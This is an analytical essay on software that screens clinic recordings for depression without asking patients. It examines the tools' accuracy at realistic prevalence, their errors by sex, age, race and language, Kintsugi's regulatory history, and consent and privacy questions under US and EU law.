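Most clinics would probably have fewer depressed patients than this. Chen and colleagues argue that their prevalence is realistic because if doctors diagnose about 11% of patients and miss half of all cases, the true figure must be near 22%. But only 6.3% of patients screened positive in the San Francisco practices described earlier, and Mazur and colleagues cite a US rate of 8.6% for major depressive episodes. At a prevalence of 8%, with the same error rates, the software would correctly flag 59 of every 1,000 patients, miss 21 and wrongly flag about 305, so only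 about 16% of the flags would be correct.

Even a "correct" flag here means only that the patient scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Negeri and colleagues put the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity for major depression at 85% each. If 22.8% of a group score 10 or more, the share with major depression, *p*, satisfies

0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*) = 0.228

which makes *p* about 11%. That is also close to the rate among the patients with physical complaints in the general-practice study at the start. If the software is only good at predicting the questionnaire result, with no extra ability to recognize major depression, then about 75 of the 423 flagged patients would have major depression. That is 18% of the flags.

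Chen and colleagues compare their models with unaided doctors and find the models' performance encouraging. The models' flags were correct about as often as doctors' diagnoses in the studies pooled by Mitchell and colleagues (42%), and the models found 68% to 74% of depressed patients, compared with about 50% for the doctors. In 1,000 visits with the study's rate of depression, doctors with those error rates would correctly identify 114 patients and wrongly identify 144. GPT-OSS would correctly identify 54 more patients than the doctors and wrongly identify 111 more. The comparison is also not quite fair to the doctors, because Mitchell and colleagues checked them against research interviews, while the software was checked only against questionnaire scores.

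A sensible clinic would give the PHQ-9 to patients the software flags. Using the software this way would spare 58% of patients the questionnaire but miss 26% of those who would have scored 10 or more. The two-question PHQ-2 is already used to decide who needs the PHQ-9. In the study by Levis and colleagues, it spared about as many people the longer form and missed only about 5% of the cases that the full PHQ-9 would have found. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their patients and in how they define depression.

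These numbers weaken the ethical case for screening patients without asking them. Screening does benefit some of the 168 correctly flagged patients, because their depression would otherwise go unrecognized, especially in a clinic that does not use questionnaires. But the clinic also draws a sensitive conclusion about 423 people who came in about something else, and it is wrong about 255 of them. A false flag can do lasting harm if it enters the medical record. At a prevalence of 8%, five out of six flags are wrong, and a doctor who notices this may start to ignore them.

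For half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 8%, the software would have to flag only about 6% of people without depression, down from 33%, while keeping the same sensitivity.

### Paid volunteers and insurance calls

Two larger projects have tested depression software on other kinds of speech. Mazur and colleagues recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Participants consented, filled in the PHQ-9 and recorded an answer of at least 25 seconds to the question "How was your day?" Of the 14,898 people left after exclusions, the researchers used 10,442 to train Kintsugi's software and the other 4,456 to test it. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned equity in it.

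The software had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%, but these figures leave out the 920 people whose results were "uncertain". This group seems to have had about the same proportion of depressed people as the rest. If so, the software gave a positive result to only about 57% of all the depressed people in the test. An uncertain result is better than a wrong one, provided that someone does the further evaluation. The researchers had already excluded 6,574 otherwise eligible people, nearly a third of the total, because their audio files were invalid. A clinic would have to find another way to screen such patients.

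Karlin and colleagues began with 2,086 calls, recorded between 2019 and 2023, with members of Highmark Health, an insurer and health system based in Pittsburgh. Ellipsis Health, which makes the software, ran the analysis. During each call, a case manager had asked the PHQ-9 questions aloud. Annotators covered that part of the audio with white noise and deleted it from the transcript. The software then used words and sound to predict the score on the first eight questions, leaving out the one about self-harm. In a final test on 671 calls, for which Ellipsis did not have the scores in advance, the AUROC was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. The predicted scores were off by about four points on average.

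The next table shows what each set of error rates would mean at a prevalence of 8%.

| | Chen and colleagues | Mazur and colleagues | Karlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech analyzed | Primary care visits | Answers to "How was your day?" | Calls with case managers |
| People in the test | 1,108 | 4,456 | 671 |
| Share counted as depressed | 22.8% | About 45% | 56% |
| Sensitivity | 73.9% | 71.3% | 72% |
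| Specificity | 66.9% | 73.5% | 72% |
| Positive predictive value at 8% prevalence | 16% | 19% | 18% |

Mazur and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 69.3%, compared with 39.8% for primary care visits. Most of the gap arises because nearly half of their participants were depressed. They note that depressed people may be more likely to volunteer for a study of depression.

Only the primary care study is truly passive. Its patients filled in a PHQ-9 because the researchers needed a score to check the software against, but the visits were ordinary ones. Kintsugi's volunteers made their recordings so researchers could look for depression in them. The insurance calls are a borderline case, because Highmark had recorded them for quality and training. But more than 80% were calls with licensed mental health professionals, and the member had answered depression questions during the same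 call. Removing the questions from the recording does not remove their effect on the rest of the conversation. The final test included only 110 calls about medical or surgical care, and on those the average error rose from 4.0 to 4.4 points.

The insurance study also provides some evidence that the software can be right when the questionnaire is wrong. Karlin and colleagues selected 42 calls in which the predicted and actual scores differed by at least two severity categories. Therapists who didn't know either score listened to these calls, and their ratings agreed with the software twice as often as with the questionnaire. So some apparent false flags could be people who understated their symptoms on the questionnaire. But these calls were only about 2% of the total, and the therapists based their ratings on the same conversations as the software.

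Other studies report much higher accuracy, usually from small samples. Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz (2025), in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning*, used recordings of 189 people talking to a virtual interviewer and reached an AUROC of 0.88 by combining sound, words and other measurements. They tested the model only on recordings from the same collection. They also describe another team's model whose F1 score, a combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.96 on development data to 0.67 on test data. Mao and colleagues criticize the field for relying on small, unrepresentative, non-clinical samples. Of the 99 language studies in their review, only two used a clinician's diagnosis to decide who was depressed.

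### Words, voice and anxiety

Later work by Kintsugi's own machine-learning team complicates Mazur and colleagues' claim that voice biomarkers are a purely physical signal, free of the biases of software that interprets what people say. In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) trained a successor model on recordings of people talking about subjects such as a favorite holiday or sport. The best version had a sensitivity and specificity of about 71% in a test on more than 5,000 people.

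The software does not produce a transcript, for reasons of privacy and consent. But the developers trained it to imitate a second model that reads transcripts, so it can pick up some of what people say from the sound alone. To test how much the words mattered, Abramenko and colleagues made synthetic copies of the voices in 590 recordings and had every copy read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and it was 0.67 with a passage from *1984*. Part of the drop may have come from the synthetic voices and literary prose, which were not in the training data. The voice seems to carry some information about depression, but a clinic could not honestly tell patients that this software ignores what they say.

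The software also cannot distinguish depression from anxiety. Depressed people are often anxious too, and participants' scores on the depression and anxiety questionnaires had a correlation of 0.846. But the software's two scores had a correlation of 0.999, which makes them practically the same number. Abramenko and colleagues do not know why. The software might flag a patient for depression because they are nervous about knee surgery. The released model provides no support for the claim by Grace Chang, Kintsugi's founder, that voice biomarkers capture physical differences between conditions. She had made that claim to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

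Results from the voice alone can also be much worse. In the small interview study by Weber and colleagues, the model that used only audio had an AUROC of 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the words alone gave 0.60.

### Errors by sex, age, race and language

Overall error rates can hide large differences between groups of patients. In the study by Mazur and colleagues, the clearest difference was between men and women. The software missed 41% of depressed men and 26% of depressed women (sensitivity of 59.3% and 74.0%). Among people who were not depressed, it wrongly flagged 16% of men and 31% of women (specificity of 83.9% and 68.9%).

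Men made up only 27% of the people whose recordings the company used for training. The researchers also suggest that software may associate a masculine voice with a low chance of depression, because fewer men than women are depressed. Mao and colleagues describe the same risk across the field. A lower cut-off for men would find more of those who are depressed, but it would also flag more who are not. The clinic would then have to explain why it flags a man but not a woman with the same score.

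Results for people aged 60 and over were similar to those for men, with a sensitivity of 63.4% and a specificity of 86.8%. Kintsugi had argued that its software was especially needed for older adults, who tend to underreport their symptoms. In the insurance study, by contrast, predictions were most accurate for people aged 65 and over, with an average error of 3.6 points. The Ellipsis software uses words as well as sound, so a clinic cannot assume that one product's results for older patients apply to another.

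Differences by race and ethnicity were smaller and less certain. In the study by Mazur and colleagues, sensitivity was 80.3% for Hispanic, 72.4% for Black, 70.7% for white, and 67.4% for Asian and Pacific Islander participants. The confidence intervals overlap, so some or all of these gaps could be due to chance. The study could also miss a bias in the questionnaire. If people in one group tend to understate their symptoms on the PHQ-9, software trained on their answers will tend to underestimate their depression too, and those underestimates will appear correct when compared with the PHQ-9.

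Karlin and colleagues had no data on race, but they compared members by the social vulnerability of their neighborhoods, using an index of poverty, unemployment, crowded housing and other factors. In the final test, the average error was 3.8 points for people in the least vulnerable areas and 4.6 points for those in the most vulnerable, though the latter group had only 51 people. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.81 and a sensitivity and specificity of 72% for every subgroup in that test, whether by age, sex, type of call or neighborhood. Identical results are implausible in groups this small, especially as the other measures vary. The overall figures may have been entered in the subgroup tables by mistake, so the tables are poor evidence that the software works equally well for everyone.

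Software that analyzes words may work less well for some racial groups. Tieleman and colleagues cite a study titled *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. In the primary care visits, two of the strongest markers of depression were frequent use of "I" and related pronouns, and a less positive emotional tone. If these markers work for one racial group and not another, the same way of speaking should lead to different conclusions about patients from each group. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy by race, so we do not know whether this affected their models.

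Most of this software has had little testing in languages other than English. Karlin and colleagues treated calls in other languages, most of them with an interpreter, as mistakes in the data set. Mazur and colleagues accepted only recordings in English. Kintsugi later released its model publicly, and the documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, says most of the training data was American English with a broad range of accents. It warns of possible bias by language, accent and demographic group, but gives no error rates by accent. Accents can also cause errors in software that works from transcripts, because any words the speech recognizer gets wrong go into the depression score.

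If the San Francisco practices replaced their translated questionnaires with English-only software, the language gap they had nearly closed would return.

### Canary Ambient and Kintsugi

Some companies have already built products for visits like the knee patient's. In October 2024, Canary Speech, a company in Utah, launched Canary Ambient, software for clinics and call centers that works "while listening in the background" (Canary Speech, 2024). It separates the voices, identifies the clinician and the patient, and gives results during the conversation. It looks for signs of depression, anxiety, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease without requiring the patient to answer extra questions. Customers can have it analyze one speaker or both, so a clinic could presumably use it on its own doctors.

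Canary Speech says the results help clinicians identify patients who may benefit from additional screening. Its launch announcement gives no sensitivity, specificity or other measure of accuracy. Without those figures, a clinic cannot estimate how many of the product's flags would be wrong.

Kintsugi wanted its software to work in much the same way. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Chang's slides for the FDA committee's November 2025 meeting, describes a program that runs during a telehealth visit or care call, gives the clinician a cue to explore further and is "invisible to the patient". Chang argued that even if the software could not decide in 35% of cases, results for the other 65% would be a 15-fold improvement, because fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include mental health screening. The 15-fold figure includes incorrect results as well as correct ones.

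Kintsugi needed the FDA's permission to sell the software as a screening device. It chose the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of lower-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The company met with the agency four times between 2022 and 2025 to discuss matters such as how to design its main study. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* lists a planned enrollment of 1,000 people, a start in March 2025 and a planned completion in November 2025. According to Chang, the study compared the software with a structured diagnostic interview, which is a much better test than a comparison with the PHQ-9. The slides call the software validated but do not report its sensitivity and specificity in that study.

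Kintsugi ran out of money and closed in February 2026 without FDA clearance. Accounts differ on whether it had filed its De Novo request. The slides mention the study "in its FDA De Novo submission", as if the company had already filed it. In the farewell letter *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang wrote that the company had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could even suggest that it had received clearance.

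The evidence that Kintsugi never filed is stronger. The FDA's summary of the November meeting calls the submission "upcoming", and the agency would know whether it had received one. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says the company never filed. Hart interviewed Chang for *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (2026) and reported that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission. Kintsugi most likely held its preliminary meetings with the FDA but never made the formal request.

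Chang blamed the slow process, which federal government shutdowns had delayed further. Innolitics, which sells advice on getting devices through the FDA, says Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work. It says other companies avoid FDA review by presenting their products as general wellness tools or as decision support for clinicians. Canary Speech describes Canary Ambient as "clinical decision support software", and its launch announcement does not mention FDA clearance.

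Kintsugi has closed, but anyone can now download its model for free, including employers and insurers. Hart raised this prospect with Chang, who thought underuse was a more realistic risk than misuse. Chang's slides had called the software "language-agnostic", but Kintsugi's documentation limits the released version to recordings of a single person speaking English. A clinic would therefore have to isolate the knee patient's voice before using it. The FDA never cleared the model, and its own developers found that it wrongly flags nearly three in ten people who are not depressed.

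## Whether agreeing to be recorded covers analysis for depression

Suppose the knee patient's doctor uses Abridge's script, which gives note-taking as the reason for recording, and the patient says yes. The clinic then runs a second program on the recording to screen the patient for depression. This is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The patient may have agreed only to note-taking, or to anything that might help the clinic look after them.

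### Consent to a named purpose

People usually consent to something for a particular reason. A patient who lets a nurse draw blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to a drug test on the leftover blood, even though it would not require another draw. The knee patient heard one reason for the recording and may have agreed because of it.

The same is sometimes true in American law. The chiropractor convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act had his patients' permission to record them, but not for sales coaching. Gerke and Simon think a health system could face claims under state wiretapping or privacy law unless patients consent to all the relevant activities. They warn that a consent form broad enough to cover everything might protect a clinic but still make patients less willing to speak openly.

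Depression analysis also creates new information. A patient might mention a canceled holiday and say something about sleep, and the program turns these remarks into an estimate of the patient's mental health, which the patient never offered and may not have known. Even patients who choose carefully what to tell a doctor can't easily judge what software will infer from it.

In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2025) treat such inferences as the distinctive feature of software that monitors people through phones and wearables. They interviewed 102 people: adolescent patients, caregivers, clinicians, developers, and scholars of ethics, law and policy. Interviewees warned that software could misclassify patients and damage their relationships with clinicians if nobody considered the context and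 what the data meant to the patient. The adolescents mostly had conditions such as autism, anxiety or Tourette's, and the interviews concerned continuous monitoring, so this is only indirect evidence about an adult with a sore knee.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why reuse can seem wrong even when the data never leave the clinic. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the norms of its setting. She describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. At an ordinary knee visit, the patient tells the doctor about symptoms, in confidence, to get help with them. When the second program is running, the doctor still receives information about the patient, but it is a mental-health estimate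 sent by a program, and the patient's decision to speak no longer controls what the doctor learns.

That makes the new flow suspect, but Nissenbaum allows a new practice to override existing norms if it serves the aims and values of the setting better than the old one did. The main aim of medicine is health, so a depression program could pass this test if it reliably helped patients, but not if it produced mostly false alarms.

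*In the Medical Privacy of One's Own Home* distinguishes privacy tied to a setting, such as clinical care, from privacy tied to the content of the data. Under a content-based view, mental health information is sensitive wherever it goes, so a clinic could not justify analyzing a recording for depression just by keeping the result between patient and doctor.

### Tools doctors already use without asking

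The opposing argument starts from current medical practice, in which doctors don't usually tell patients about automatic electrocardiogram (ECG) readers or rule-based risk scores, though these affect treatment. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu make this point in an article in the medical journal JAMA, summarized by Stanford Health Policy under the same title, *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). Doctors also don't ask permission to notice things. A doctor who thinks the knee patient sounds low may follow it up, and most patients would think less of a doctor who didn't. If the doctor may form that suspicion unaided, it is not obvious why software needs separate permission to help, provided that the result goes only to the doctor and is used only for the patient's care.

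Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems*, goes further, arguing that clinicians do nothing wrong by not telling patients about software that supports their decisions. Some ethicists want disclosure because such software can be biased or fail in a new clinic. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix an unsafe tool, restrict it or stop using it, and that telling patients about the danger shifts responsibility onto them. Hatherley also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases.

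Others argue that patients must be told about AI because they have a right to refuse it over reasonable worries about how it will change society. Hatherley objects that the same reasoning would let patients refuse any part of medicine whose effect on society reasonably worried them, including the way insurers manage care.

These are good arguments about how a doctor reaches a judgment, but the knee patient would object to anyone looking for depression at all. A patient with electrodes on their chest knows that someone is examining their heart, and automatic analysis only changes how the trace is first read. A program that helped a doctor assess a patient who came in about low mood would be similar. The knee patient doesn't know that a mental health assessment is taking place, so the clinic would be withholding the fact that it is screening them as well as its use of software.

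The comparison between this analysis and a doctor noticing signs of depression is harder to answer. Patients expect doctors to notice things and can see who is listening, but they don't expect software to measure the jitter in their voice at every visit. The comparison gives doctors a reason to want help with detection, but it doesn't mean that a patient who agreed to note-taking also agreed to the analysis. At most, it suggests that the clinic might not need consent for the analysis, in which case it would still have to decide what to tell patients.

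Surveys suggest that patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. Mello, Char and Xu cite recent surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified of its use. Psychiatric News (2024) reports that this wish for notification was stronger than an earlier survey had found for other uses of health information or biological samples. But these questions were about AI in general, and people may want far more notices than they would read.

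### Two decades of reusing the same recordings

Chen and colleagues reused recordings in this way when they analyzed visits for depression. The recordings come from Establishing Focus, a trial of doctors' behavior that ran from 2002 to 2006. It tested whether brief training helped doctors organize a visit and set priorities with the patient. The grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes hopes of spreading a successful program to other practices and to professional training.

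Researchers have since used the recordings for several other purposes. In 2011, Vannoy and Robins used them to study how doctors talked about suicide with depressed patients. *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals from the Content of Clinical Conversations* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2024) looked for racial bias in 782 of the visits. Using software, the researchers found that doctors showed more warmth, engagement and attentiveness toward white patients than toward others. *SocialLM* (Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify 20 social behaviors in three-minute segments, including the patient's sadness and distress. The study that scored whole visits for depression followed in 2026.

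None of these steps is very large. The study of racial bias was still about how doctors treat patients. It used scores that a trained observer had given each segment of 91 visits for traits including patient sadness, which the coding scheme also labels "depression". But the first study measured doctors and the last measured patients' mental health, so a series of small steps can lead to data being used for a purpose very different from the one people agreed to.

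Chen and colleagues do not report what the patients agreed to. The patients had filled in a PHQ-9 at the visit, so they knew that someone was collecting information about their mood, and they might not have minded a later study of depression. But answering nine questions about depression is different from agreeing to let software estimate it from everything else they said, and a completed PHQ-9 does not show that the consent form also covered that analysis.

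Bedmutha and colleagues describe the safeguards for their own analysis. Ethics boards at the collaborating institutions approved it as secondary research. The team cannot release the recordings publicly, and other researchers must ask about a data-use agreement. Ethics approval doesn't establish that patients consented to the new purpose. US research rules let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Reusing old recordings can meet those conditions. Tracing more than a thousand people after 20 years would be hard, and some will have died. The racial bias study also shows that reuse can serve patients' interests.

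A clinic with a depression program cannot use this justification. Chen and colleagues were testing models on old visits, whereas a clinic would send a flag about a named person to that person's doctor. Researchers can often remove names from their data, and HIPAA does not apply to properly de-identified information, but a flag without a name would be useless. Nobody in 2002 could have asked patients about language models that did not yet exist, but a clinic that has already bought the software knows what it plans to do and can ask patients when they come in.

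### The framework of Mello, Char and Xu

In their JAMA article, Mello, Char and Xu propose that clinics decide what to tell patients about each AI tool by considering the risk of physical harm and how much opportunity patients have to exercise agency, meaning to do something useful with the information. If both are high, the clinic should ask for consent. If only one is high, it should notify the patient, and if both are low, it doesn't need to do either.

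In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello divides the risk of harm into three parts: the risk the tool poses, the likelihood that errors will reach patients, and the severity of the potential harm.

A depression program would often make errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 visits, GPT-OSS produced 255 false flags and missed 60 cases. The effect of these errors on patients depends on what the clinic does next. If the doctor gives flagged patients the PHQ-9 and interviews those who score high, most false flags should lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. But if the doctor prescribes antidepressants based on the flag alone, some patients will take drugs they do not need and risk the side effects.

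A missed case can be more serious, because untreated depression can end in suicide. The physical risk is fairly low when the software supplements the clinic's ordinary screening questionnaire and considerably higher when it replaces it. The software could also leave missed patients worse off if doctors take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

Under the framework, patients have agency if they can opt out of the tool or change their behavior in ways that promote their interests. The clinic could easily switch off the depression program for one patient and still get a note from the scribe. A patient who knows about the program could also bring up their mood themselves, or explain that they sound flat because of a new painkiller. Because agency is high, the clinic should at least notify patients when the software supplements the questionnaire, and ask for consent when the software replaces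 it.

This result depends on two features of the framework that fit depression screening poorly. First, the framework counts only physical harm, while a patient might worry more about who will see the screening result or what the doctor will think of them. If those harms counted, the risk would be high in both cases and the clinic would need consent. Second, the framework scores how much agency patients have, which the clinic partly controls. A clinic could lower that score by installing the program with no way to turn it off, then argue that it owed patients less.

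Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on the JAMA article, criticizes the article's reliance on human oversight. Mello, Char and Xu treat risk as low if the person reviewing a tool's output is likely to catch its errors, but they acknowledge that busy staff may defer to software or not know its weaknesses. The commentary also doubts that health care organizations can assess the risks, citing a 2025 survey in which only 8% of organizations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks. An organization that can't measure the risk has a reason to call it low, because it then doesn't have to act. A clinic should have to show how often its doctors catch false depression flags before relying on them to do so.

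Mello, Char and Xu reasonably worry about telling patients too much. They cite evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated them lower after learning that AI had drafted them. A hospital patient may also encounter dozens of AI tools. Even where Mello and her colleagues see no need for disclosure at the visit, they still want organizations to be open about AI in general and to involve patients in governing it, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

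Mello lists six things for a clinic to cover when it does notify patients: that it uses an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the organization believes it improves care, how the organization monitors its performance (including in subgroups), and any choice the patient has. For depression software, the hardest parts to write would be why the organization believes the tool improves care and how it monitors performance. A clinic that relied on Canary Speech's launch announcement, for example, would have no accuracy figures to report.

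Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that consent cannot make it acceptable to use a tool whose safety, effectiveness and fairness nobody has established. In their view, a clinic should decide which tools to leave to patients' choice only after these have been established. They give the example of a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, which they would leave to individual choice. They contrast this with automatic warnings for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which are part of how a hospital runs and which neither patients nor clinicians can usually turn off.

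A passive depression program concerns mental health, as the chatbot does, but analyzes data in the background, as the sepsis alert does. The subject matter should count for more in deciding whether to ask patients first. Hospital patients expect staff to watch for sudden deterioration, and hardly anyone would decline it. Sensible people differ on whether they want their mental health assessed during a knee appointment, and the clinic can easily respect either answer.

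### Opt-in, opt-out and notice

A clinic that tells patients about the analysis can follow one of three rules, though the wording patients see might differ by only a sentence. Under opt-in, the clinic analyzes the recording only after the patient says yes. Under opt-out, it analyzes the recording unless the patient says no. Under notice, it tells patients but gives them no choice.

| Rule | Sample wording |
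|---|---|
| Opt-in | "Separately from the note, software can check this recording for signs of depression. It is often wrong, so I'd talk to you before acting on a result. Would you like it to? Your care is the same either way." |
| Opt-out | "Separately from the note, software will check this recording for signs of depression. It is often wrong, so I'd talk to you before acting on a result. If you'd rather it didn't, I'll switch it off, and your care is the same either way." |
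| Notice | "Separately from the note, software checks recordings here for signs of depression. It is often wrong, so I'd talk to you before acting on a result." |

The consent rule can greatly affect how many people take part. The best figures come from HIV testing. In a randomized trial published in the BMJ in 2016, Montoy, Dow and Kaplan offered tests to 4,800 emergency patients in San Francisco. When patients had to request a test, 38% had one. When staff told them they would be tested unless they declined, 66% did. When staff asked a neutral yes-or-no question, which the researchers called active choice, 51% did.

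If patients responded in the same way to depression software, the rules would have the following effects in the same example of 1,000 visits.

| Rule | Patients correctly flagged | Patients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 64 | 97 |
| Active choice | 86 | 131 |
| Opt-out | 111 | 168 |
| Notice | 168 | 255 |

By this estimate, opt-in would lose 104 of the 168 correct flags and avoid 158 false ones, while opt-out would lose 57 correct flags and avoid 87 false ones. The true losses could be higher if depressed patients are more likely to decline, or much lower if people mind software less than a blood test. If patients refused as rarely as they refused Kaiser Permanente's scribe (under 0.5%), opt-out would lose about one correct flag per 1,000 visits, though refusals could also be that rare because patients hadn't read the clinic's notice.

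Asking for permission takes time as well. If the opt-in wording and the patient's answer take 30 seconds, 1,000 visits require more than eight hours of staff time. Asking once a year would take less, but patients may forget what they agreed to. A clinic that has 30 seconds to ask permission could also use them to ask the two PHQ-2 questions instead. Opt-in gives patients the most control, but it removes most of the reason for screening passively.

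In theory, notifying patients is the cheapest rule to administer and misses the fewest cases of depression. But patients who object can only say less or find another clinic. Spector-Bagdady and London make a similar complaint about the forms patients sign on arrival, since patients must accept everything in them or go without care at that clinic.

More elaborate forms of consent suit other kinds of care better. TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* recommends opt-in consent for scribes and suggests letting patients decline recording at more sensitive visits. That helps someone who plans to discuss drug use, but not the knee patient, who has no reason to think of the appointment as sensitive. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose "personalized roadmaps", in which patient and clinician agree in advance what to monitor, when to share results, what score should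 prompt action, and what to do when the software's results conflict with what the patient says. This would be worthwhile for someone in long-term treatment for depression, but it would take longer than most knee appointments.

Opt-out consent seems the best compromise for a screening program backed by good evidence, as long as someone tells patients aloud that they can decline and declining actually stops the analysis. Until that evidence exists, opt-in consent is easier to defend, because the clinic is in effect asking patients to help test the software.

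### Opt-out HIV testing as a precedent

American medicine has already moved from specific to general consent in testing for HIV, a heavily stigmatized condition. Many states once required specific written consent for the test, often along with counseling. In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended routine opt-out testing for patients aged 13 to 64 in all health care settings. Clinics would tell patients about the test and let them decline. General consent to medical care would be enough, with no separate form or required prevention counseling.

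The CDC's reasons for routine HIV testing resemble the case for passive depression screening. About a quarter of Americans with HIV did not know they had it. Doctors who tested only patients who seemed at risk missed many infections, and effective treatment was available. Testing everyone also meant that the offer of a test no longer implied anything about a patient's sex life or drug use. Similarly, when software scores every visit for depression, the doctor does not have to single anyone out.

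Critics including the American Civil Liberties Union objected to dropping specific written consent and counseling. They argued that busy clinics would then test some people who had not understood that they could refuse, and that a positive result could expose those people to discrimination before they had support. The trial in San Francisco gives this objection some weight. Patients' medical need for a test did not depend on how staff worded the offer, yet acceptance differed by 28 percentage points depending on the wording. Some of the extra patients who accepted probably wanted a test and had not thought to ask, but others may just have gone along with it.

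Even under the CDC's HIV testing policy, testing had to be voluntary and patients had to know about it. Clinics were to explain HIV and what the results meant, orally or in writing, and give patients a chance to ask questions. A depression screening program that relied only on patients' consent to note-taking would fall well short of this standard.

The two conditions also differ greatly. An HIV test with a specificity of 99.8% would give a false positive to about 2 of every 1,000 uninfected people, and further laboratory tests can usually confirm or rule out infection. The depression model would wrongly flag about 330 of every 1,000 people who are not depressed, and each of them would need a questionnaire or an interview. HIV is also infectious, so diagnosis and treatment protect other people as well as the patient. This gives a health system a reason to press people a little to be tested,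 but that reason applies far less to depression.

An HIV test is also hard to miss, because someone has to take blood or swab the patient's mouth. Even a patient who ignored the explanation can still ask what the test is for. Depression software needs nothing more from the patient once the recording exists, so patients rely on the clinic to tell them about the analysis beforehand. The CDC also allowed clinics to end routine testing if they found undiagnosed HIV in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A clinic that adopted opt-out depression scoring could set a similar limit, such as a minimum share of flags that interviews must confirm for the program to continue.

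### Illinois law on detecting mental states

Most recording laws apply to capturing a conversation, and few cover what software may infer from it. But in Illinois, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, forbids licensed therapy professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even with the client's consent. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

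The ban covers psychologists, social workers, counselors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, among others, but the definition of "licensed professional" leaves out physicians. The knee patient's doctor could therefore use depression software that a social worker in the same clinic could not. The Act's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI, which may explain why it takes little account of family doctors.

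The exclusion is also badly drafted. Another section allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy services, defined to include diagnosing mental health conditions. Read literally, the two provisions together would stop psychiatrists from practicing, since they are physicians. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading, but the wording leaves some doubt about how the Act treats a doctor who screens for depression with AI.

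The Act's consent rules are more useful as a model. Before using AI to help with records of a recorded or transcribed therapy session, a professional must tell the client in writing about the AI and its specific purpose, and get written consent that the client can revoke. Accepting a general document that describes AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent. By this standard, neither agreement to a note-taking tool nor a line in an intake form would cover depression analysis.

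### European law on emotion recognition and health data

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from technical processing of their physical or behavioral characteristics. Since February 2025, the Act has banned such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover patients in a clinic, but it could cover the clinic's staff. A European hospital that used a product like Canary Ambient to monitor its doctors' moods would probably break the law.

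The EU AI Act does not specify whether depression counts as an emotion. It lists sadness as an example and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Depression is a disorder rather than an emotion, but software usually detects it partly through signs of sadness. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission said that the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace covers software for detecting depression or burnout there, and that the medical exception does not apply. This suggests that the Commission treats detecting depression as emotion recognition.

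Under the same guidelines, inferring emotion from the content of written text does not count as using biometric data. A program that measured the knee patient's pitch and pauses would probably be an emotion recognition system, while one that analysed the scribe's transcript probably would not, even if both produced the same flag. Since August 2026, clinics that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. The patient's right to know under this rule would depend on whether the software used the sound or the words, which makes little difference to the patient.

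The AI Act can still apply to transcript software. Software intended to help diagnose depression is normally a medical device in the EU, and the Act treats it as high-risk if an outside body has to certify the device. Its developer must then meet requirements for data quality, risk management and human oversight. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for emotion recognition and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

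The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether the software uses sound or text. It gives special protection to data concerning health, including mental health, and the EU's Court of Justice has read this to include inferences. In 2022 the court held that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. In 2024 it held that a customer's order from an online pharmacy is health data even when the medicine is only probably for that customer. A depression score is a probability about a named patient's health, so it almost certainly counts as health data, even if it is wrong.

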